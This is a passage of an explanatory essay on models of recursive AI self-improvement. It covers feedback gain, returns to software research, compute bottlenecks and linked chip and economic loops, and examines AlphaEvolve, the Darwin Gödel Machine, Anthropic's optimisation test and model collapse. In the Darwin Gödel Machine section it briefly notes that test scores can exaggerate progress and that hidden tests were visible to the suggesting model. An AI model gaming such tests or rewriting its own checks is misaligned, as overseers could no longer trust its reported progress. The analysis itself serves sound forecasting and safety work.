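Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1. A company that doubles its research staff or buys more chips will improve its AI systems faster, but also use up the easy improvements faster. In Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel, leaving R unchanged. Conversely, if R is only slightly above 1, improvements amplify so slowly at first that nobody could tell the result from an ordinary speed-up. To estimate R, researchers would have to measure the feedback gain and the growing difficulty of research separately, over several generations. Burtsev says the evidence doesn't yet separate them.

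The delay τ between an improvement and its return as better research limits how fast amplification can go. Let v be the current pace of progress and λ now stand for the rate at which the effect of a small improvement grows. Burtsev's equation for λ, divided through by vσ, is

1 + λ/(vσ) = R × e^(−λτ).

As research gets faster, v rises and the second term on the left shrinks towards zero. What remains is 1 = R × e^(−λτ), so λ can never exceed

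ln R / τ.

With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can double no more than once every six months, however much money the company spends. With an R of 1.1 and the same delay, doubling takes at least 3.6 years. Raising R from 2 to 4 doubles the maximum growth rate, and so does halving the delay.

R can also fall back below 1. In Burtsev's simulations, the difficulty of research grows without bound as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, halfway to that limit, and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The delay is six months throughout. The table gives the time from 2026 to each threshold.

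| Feedback gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the first row to match surveys of experts, and no data determine the other rows. They show that feedback can speed up progress substantially even when R stays below the threshold of 1 or barely passes it. In the second row, R never comes near 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third, R passes 1 only slightly and temporarily, yet the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. This fits Thorstad's view that research difficulty eventually outweighs feedback, but AI can advance a great deal before then.

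Burtsev adds two complications. The first is that companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their joint R is 1.1, so improvements amplify across the industry even though they would fade within either company alone.

Software may also improve faster than companies can build data centres to run it. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI and that capacity grows at only 25 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If companies have twice the capacity AGI needs when it arrives, they would take nearly 16 more years to build enough for superintelligence. In the third row of the table, the software would be ready in 12 years. But Suleyman says the leading laboratories increase their capacity about fourfold each year, and at that pace they would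 have enough in less than three years.

### A tenfold speed-up

The search for singular growth can distract from the simpler case of a one-time speed-up. Ord represents a tenfold speed-up by replacing A(t) with A(10t), which preserves the shape of the curve.

In the worked example, a tenfold speed-up would cut the fixed generation time from twelve months to about five weeks, so the sixfold improvement that took ten years would take one. After ten years, ability would have grown 83 millionfold, compared with about 200-fold for the machines whose growth accelerated until their generation time reached the three-month floor.

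Ord worries that safety research, decisions within companies and wider society's response might not speed up to match. The gap between competitors would also widen. At ten times the usual pace, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has a lead equal to five years of progress at today's speed.

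## Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips

A chain of machines that had to wait for new chips could not advance very fast, but an AI company can run better software on the processors it already owns. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software and nobody added another chip.

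Software here means everything apart from the hardware, including the design of neural networks, the methods for training them, and the tools that let a trained model carry out longer tasks. Whether software progress could accelerate without more hardware matters for policy, because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or limiting the computation used in training. If it could, those rules would miss much of the change.

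### How better software adds researchers

Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a good human one. The researchers then find a way to do the same thinking with half the computation, so the same chips can run 200,000 of them. In general,

L = K × A / c,

where L is research labour, K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the computation one researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, K stays the same and research labour grows in proportion to A.

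Automated AI research follows the same relation as the imaginary chips that did their own research, so growth accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the simplest model of recursive self-improvement. The conventional test, as with chips, is to compare past growth in the technology with past growth in research effort.

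Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the requirement instead rises from 2 papers to 3 and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

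The value of r determines how the doubling times change. Software doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Both sequences in the table start with a doubling time of one month.

| Software doubling | Days with r = 0.7 | Days with r = 1.4 |
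|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 25 |
| Third | 55 | 20 |
| Fourth | 74 | 17 |
| Fifth | 100 | 14 |
| Tenth | 440 | 5 |
| All ten together | about 1,630 | 146 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about four and a half years with an r of 0.7 and less than five months with an r of 1.4. In the model, improvement becomes infinite after 169 days with the higher r. But the first two doublings take 71 days with an r of 0.7 and 55 days with an r of 1.4. Eth and Davidson also give a sequence in which each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last (30 days, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8), which corresponds to an r of 3.

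Even the slower sequence, with an r of 0.7, starts fast, improving software about 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

They start from a doubling time of one month because they expect a very large number of automated researchers. In 2025, a company that had enough computing power to train a leading model could use it to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems to match human researchers may need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the fast doublings would not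 begin until the systems needed less computation for the same work.

All this assumes that the copies can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and separates two effects of better technology, which lets the same chips do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, adding copies can't make up for the tasks that still need people. If a 1 per cent improvement in technology shrinks the human share by 0.5 per cent, doubling the level of technology shrinks it by 29 per cent.

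### Estimates of r for software

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software has improved. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software efficiency at about six months, based mostly on language models. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train these models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. By an informal estimate, the cost of running them halved every 3.6 months, but some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Progress was much less even outside AI, where one analysis found that close to half of the families of algorithms it covered had barely improved over several decades.

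To estimate research effort, Eth and Davidson draw on work by Erdil and colleagues, who counted the people who wrote papers in four fields and compared the growth in that number with the gains in efficiency.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
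| Solvers for logical conditions | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its row measures savings in practice data rather than computation. The solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. All four medians are above 1, but only the solvers' interval excludes values below 1.

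The evidence is also weaker than the intervals suggest. Each row relies on a single average rate of improvement, so Erdil and colleagues could not test whether the model fits. The solver figure is weaker still. An earlier study found that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues converted that finding into a two-year doubling time by using the pace of Moore's law.

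The data were much better for Stockfish, a free chess program, with 255 measured improvements between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model that follows the improvements over time gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio is reliable only when both quantities grow steadily, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. So in the one field with detailed data, the better estimate of r is somewhat below 1. That estimate measures the returns to running more tests rather than to having more researchers, so it may understate what additional thinking could achieve.

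Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate for computer vision, an r of 1.4, and mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which r is at least as high for language models. They then adjust the figure upwards for two reasons. Better training combines with better tools and with methods that let a model think faster, which could raise r by as much as a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly leave out, could raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is then 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them is large enough to decide whether r ends up above or below 1. Another problem is that the computer vision figure measures the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running one.

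Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports this estimate and gives about even odds that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself.

Outcomes vary widely across this range. If the first doubling again takes a month, an r of 0.4 gives three doublings in a year. At the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025, those three would take a year and a half. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings, which would take five years at the 2025 pace, take a little over six months. With an r of 3.6, ten doublings take two and a half months.

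None of these values could last, since r has to fall to zero as software approaches the best a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit is just above human ability. They expect that training the first AI systems that can automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so software would still have a lot of room to improve.

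### Experiments need chips

Researchers who improved AI software in the past had more computing power each year to test their ideas, so these estimates of r may be too high for the same reason as the estimate for Moore's law. If the stock of chips were fixed, a growing number of automated researchers would have to share it for their experiments.

How much a fixed stock of chips limits automated AI research depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without more chips.

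For example, suppose labour and chips start with equal weight. With a σ of ½, ten times as many researchers on the same chips do 1.8 times as much research, and no number of researchers can do more than twice as much. With a σ of 2.58, ten times as many researchers do 4.6 times as much, and a thousand times as many do about 330 times as much.

The condition for a software explosion changes accordingly:

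| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of chips in research |
| Below 1 | new ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

In the middle case, if chips and labour have equal weight, r must exceed 2. In the last case, software would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

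They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. For every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.58 per cent more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so chips and researchers appear to be good substitutes.

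The estimate treats a unit of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's leading model. Models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model behind the calculation doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

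Both versions have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The quantity of research computing cancels out of that estimate, which then depends only on the relation between prices and the number of staff for models of a given size. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer.

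Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This helps only if experiments of that size are still informative once the leading models have advanced. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a better algorithm improves the leading model and the experiments by the same factor, so a company still can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

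Researchers might learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computation, and a company that can trust such predictions can run a thousand small experiments with the computation needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a constant advantage like this raises the pace of research once and leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. They would plausibly save a lot of computation in these ways, but the savings would have to keep growing for as long as the acceleration lasted.

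### Algorithms that pay off at scale

More chips may also have made the algorithms look better. By one estimate, algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed.

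Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older network called the LSTM, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Even after adding improvements from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolation gives a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the scale of 2023 runs, the switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88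 per cent of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

An advantage that grows with scale gets bigger whenever a company buys more chips, even if its researchers discover nothing new. Computing budgets for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from that growth. On a fixed stock of chips, this part of the progress would stop, which could take r from above 1 to below it. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, while a hundredfold gain is 6.6. If the same research effort produced either gain, using the smaller one would cut r by more than half, from 1.4 to about 0.6.

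That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because an automated AI company would keep the large stock of chips it already had. A new algorithm that works best at that scale would deliver its full benefit, but the benefit would not keep growing. The evidence is also limited. The largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

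Another measure suggests that algorithms have improved quickly even without a rise in scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. The target stayed the same, so the growing size of leading models can't directly explain the gain. But researchers had more chips for experiments each year, and this measure can't separate the effect of those extra chips from that of better ideas.

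### Data and training time

Better training data may account for some of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, among others, who are concerned that a shortage of high-quality data could hold AI back. When people write or check the data, their work is another input from outside the loop that isn't included in a count of authors.

The opposing view, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the group that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, is that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. In reinforcement learning, the amount of practice a system needed to learn a task halved every 11 months, which fits this view. AI systems can also produce training data for their successors. This should work best where a computer can check the results, for example by running a program's tests. It is less promising where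 the data have to come from observing people or running laboratory experiments. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that better data reduced the computation needed by at most a factor of three, but they consider it too uncertain to include in their total.

A new model also has to be trained before it can help with research, and training the largest models takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains can be used to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times as efficient. They can use a factor of 3 to cut the time to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If every generation did the same, the training times would be 60 days, 20, 7, 2 and so on, and their total would never exceed 90 days.

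This would satisfy Ord's condition that the generation times have a finite sum. But efficiency used to shorten training can't also be used to make models more capable, so each generation improves less than it could have. Steps other than training also take time. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it, partly because companies can improve the tools around a model without retraining it. Ord argues that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The two positions are compatible if progress accelerates for a while and then continues at the pace set by the shortest possible generation.

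### When software, chips and the economy help one another

A real AI company would keep buying chips after it automated its research. Its AI systems could help design better chips, and the money they earned could pay for more chips. In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked sectors, growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so feedback loops that are too weak to cause explosive growth separately may cause it together.

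As a simplified example, suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, so each loop would slow down on its own. The amount of AI research labour depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^0.7 and computing power by 2^0.6. Research labour then grows by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, which is more than the doubling that produced it. Growth accelerates because the two values of r add up to more than 1.

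Forethought uses this addition rule to estimate the odds for different combinations. For chip technology, it starts from a historical r of about 5, close to the figure for Moore's law, and reduces it to 3 because only part of chip research is human thinking. It then doubles r to 6 to allow for more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because research gets harder. For chip production by robots, it argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that any improvement in their design takes r above 1.

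| Loops that AI has automated | Forethought's odds of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | about 65% |
| Chip production only | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 82 per cent. Forethought's figure for the pair is lower because the same problem could weaken both. For instance, greater intelligence may not help much with research that mostly involves waiting for physical results. The odds are rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down.

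Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches its singularity within six years with only 5 per cent automation outside software. Even this small share can matter because software alone may be just below the threshold. Suppose r is 0.9 for software and 4 for chips, and that AI does 5 per cent of chip research, so that doubling AI labour raises chip research effort by about 5 per cent of a doubling. Chips then add 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, raising the total from 0.9 to 1.1.

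Growth can accelerate slowly even after passing the threshold. In this example, with no loss from crowding among researchers, each doubling of AI research labour would take only about 1.4 per cent less time than the last. Research labour in the model would still reach infinity, but only after about 71 times as long as the first doubling took. For that to happen within six years, either the first doubling would have to take about a month or the feedback loops would have to be stronger than in this example.

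Davidson and colleagues' result also depends on software research needing no human work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from a rough calibration for 2026, that AI still contributes too little to make acceleration self-sustaining. People continue to do most of the work in the other sectors, so AI would have to take over more tasks there fast enough to keep human work from becoming a bottleneck.

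They calibrated the simulation to past trends in AI progress. If those trends relied on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, software could respond less to extra research than the simulation implies. This objection is weaker here than against a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because the supply of chips would be growing in this scenario.

The economic channel requires AI that is useful well beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these broad abilities from narrow ones, such as finding faster training algorithms. If AI improved mainly in narrow abilities, software progress could speed up without the extra economic output that is supposed to pay for more chips and more research.

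Finally, Ord's theorem shows that a literal singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero. Where the acceleration depends on new chips, that includes the time it takes to manufacture them. The six-year figure is therefore better understood as the time by which the simulation's growth would have become too fast for real factories and training runs to match.

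## AI systems that have improved parts of their own training or code

Economic models of automated research have to assume how much one round of improvement adds to the next. A few groups have partially tested this assumption by running small loops in which an AI system speeds up part of its own training or rewrites part of its own code. The main question is whether later rounds gained more than earlier ones.

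### A 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve is a system Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast version of Gemini suggests a wide range of changes to a program, and a more powerful version adds deeper ones. Automatic tests score the changed programs, and the scores determine which ones Gemini works from in the next round.

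Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a small, heavily used piece of code, called a kernel, that multiplies large tables of numbers while Gemini is training. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing their size. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the one human experts had designed, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

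The total saving was much smaller because the kernel took up only a small part of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 per cent less time. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel had accounted for only about 5.3 per cent of it, and even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved no more than that. Each further 23 per cent speed-up would also save less. The second would save 0.82 per cent of the remaining training time, and the third would save 0.67 per cent.

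If AlphaEvolve instead found a new 1 per cent gain in a different part of Gemini's training each generation, training efficiency would double after about 70 generations. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. At one generation every six months, the doubling would take 35 years. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubles about every eight months for language models, which means researchers gain 1 per cent every three or four days.

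Acceleration would also be very hard to detect with gains this small. If the feedback exponent were 2, strong enough for singular growth, and the first round brought a gain of 1 per cent, the eleventh would bring 1.11 per cent. Ordinary variation between rounds would hide the difference.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1 per cent cut in training time, because engineers can spend it on other improvements, which speeds up research more directly. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning the kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the cut was from weeks to days.

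AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It sped up a widely used component of language models by 32 per cent in one configuration. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other design software independently found the same problem later in the process.

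Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. But the update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so Google DeepMind's published results don't show whether a second round saved more than the first.

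### Why speeding up one part stalls

The kernel is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. The rule holds because the times taken by the parts add up. It also explains how a feedback loop can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

Suppose a research project takes 60 days of writing code and 40 days of waiting for experiments, and each project doubles the speed at which AI writes code. The second project then takes 30 + 40 = 70 days, and the third takes 15 + 40 = 55. In the last column of the table, each doubling also needs 20 per cent more coding and experiments than the one before.

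| Project | Coding speed | Days, if doublings stay equally hard | Days, if each doubling needs 20% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 70 | 84 |
| 3 | 4 | 55 | 79 |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 82 |
| 5 | 16 | 44 | 91 |
| 6 | 32 | 42 | 104 |

In the third column, coding speed at first grows faster than exponentially, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth becomes roughly exponential once the time per project levels off near 40 days. By the sixth project, AI writes code 32 times as fast, but a research project of the original size finishes only 2.4 times as fast, and no further improvement in coding could raise that above 2.5.

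In the last column, the acceleration lasts for only three projects. After that, the growing difficulty of the work outweighs the time saved on coding, and each doubling takes longer. Someone who measured only those three projects would see the loop speeding up.

To describe such growth spurts more generally, Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the proportional responses at each step, so one weak response can make the whole loop weak. In the example, coding takes up 60 per cent of the first project, so coding 1 per cent faster shortens the project by about 0.6 per cent. By the sixth project, the loop's earlier speedups have reduced coding to less than 5 per cent of the time. The loop is now weaker, because the same improvement shortens the project by less than 0.05 per cent.

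Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not last, though they would consider even a temporary one notable. Progress could speed up again if researchers also found a way to shorten the experiments. It could also slow if AI got very good at certain types of optimisation but contributed little to other algorithmic improvements, which would then limit the overall pace.

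### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve's feedback loop includes training a new Gemini model, which takes months. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop is much faster because it never changes the underlying model. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model open files, run commands and edit programs. The agent can rewrite that software because it is also a program.

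*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the 2025 system uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of agents that starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate language model studies a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, and the agent then makes the change to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit programs.

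Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds over about two weeks, or roughly one new version every four hours. The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and the share that the best agent fixed rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Most of the changes were practical. The original agent could view or replace only whole files, while later versions could work on a few lines at a time. Later versions could also try a task several times, take account of earlier attempts, and use a language model to choose the best solution.

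The experiment is especially useful because Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the loop removed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
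| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the third row, improved agents never do the rewriting, so there is no feedback from better coding to better rewriting. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Roughly three fifths of the gain therefore came from ordinary trial and error, and feedback accounts for at most the remaining two fifths.

Zhang and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the agents got better at rewriting. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent did all the rewriting. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the version without feedback, so some of the full system's advantage may come from extra computation.

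The archive mattered even more than the feedback. When the system kept only its newest working agent, a bad change harmed every later version, and the score on SWE-bench rose by only three points. In the full system, agents that scored worse than their parents sometimes had descendants that beat all their predecessors, as happened after dips at rounds 4 and 56. Arthur and Polak's circuits also depended on intermediate designs, although their program kept only circuits that were already an improvement.

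These results don't show that later rounds gained more than earlier ones. Progress faded quickly after the early rounds when there was no feedback and lasted longer when there was. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a run of more than 80 rounds would keep improving. They also note that the fixed language model limits what any rewriting can achieve. This fits Ord's expectation that the fastest loops soon run out of useful changes.

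Some of the gains also depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the improved agents without rewriting the agents further. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent in the original agent and 59.5 per cent in the improved one. On Polyglot, its score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The system had evolved its Polyglot agent with a weaker model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and probably fixed problems that Claude didn't have.

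Test scores can also exaggerate progress when a system uses those same scores to pick its best agent. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 sample exercises but 30.7 per cent of the full set. On SWE-bench, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the tasks an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

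*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This measure is more relevant to compounding because an agent can be good at fixing bugs without being good at producing better agents. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, improves its own tools while working on a task.

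### From a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up

The largest gain of this kind comes from a test that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs on each new model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

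This is strong evidence that AI has become much better at one part of AI research. But the test is not itself a feedback loop. Every model gets the same task, so Mythos Preview did not build on the speedups Opus 4 found, and making the test code faster does not improve the next Claude. The results therefore do not show how much the older models' skill at optimisation helped Anthropic build the newer ones.

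Anthropic also warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. The multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The code behind a leading model usually has less room for improvement, because experts have already spent months on it. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain came from a kernel that experts had already tuned.

Even a 52-fold speed-up of real code might not save much time if it applied to only part of a training run. Suppose AI can speed up code that takes 30 of a run's 100 days, and the other 70 days go on work that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. An AI that speeds up the code threefold cuts the run to 10 + 70 = 80 days, and one that speeds it up 52-fold cuts the run to about 70.6 days. The second AI's speed-up is about 17 times as large, but its run is only about 12 per cent shorter.

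Results on small models may not hold for large ones either. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

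### Loops that lose ability

A feedback loop can also make an AI system worse. Suppose a rare phrase appears once in a collection of 1,000 sentences. A model learns exactly how common each phrase is and writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the rare phrase, in which case a second model that trains only on the new sentences cannot learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 84 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for a phrase that appeared ten times in the original collection.

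Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a decline of this kind in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. When they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the rarer parts of the original data disappeared first. Errors accumulated because each round's errors became part of the next round's training data.

Keeping the original data largely prevents this. If the first 1,000 sentences stay in the collection and each model's output is added to them, the rare phrase appears at least once in every later model's training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stay within a limit when researchers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Model collapse is therefore a serious problem for a loop that discards its original data, but it is weak evidence that AI systems can't help train their successors when people keep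 the real data.

A model can learn something new from its own output only if something separates the good output from the bad. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that training on self-generated data works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where it can't. Models improved more when the check was more reliable, with formal proofs the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work the least.

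Google can reliably check AlphaEvolve's kernels by timing them on real chips. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. That feedback would be much more important than a 1 per cent saving in training time. It would still be limited to problems that a computer can score, which excludes many experiments in the natural sciences.

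Nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and this kind of improvement tends to level off. A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, and no agent can score above 100 per cent. To keep the system improving after that, somebody has to set a harder test and make sure it rewards the right thing. As long as people do this, their work is an outside input, like the growing number of researchers behind Moore's law.

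## AI at work inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

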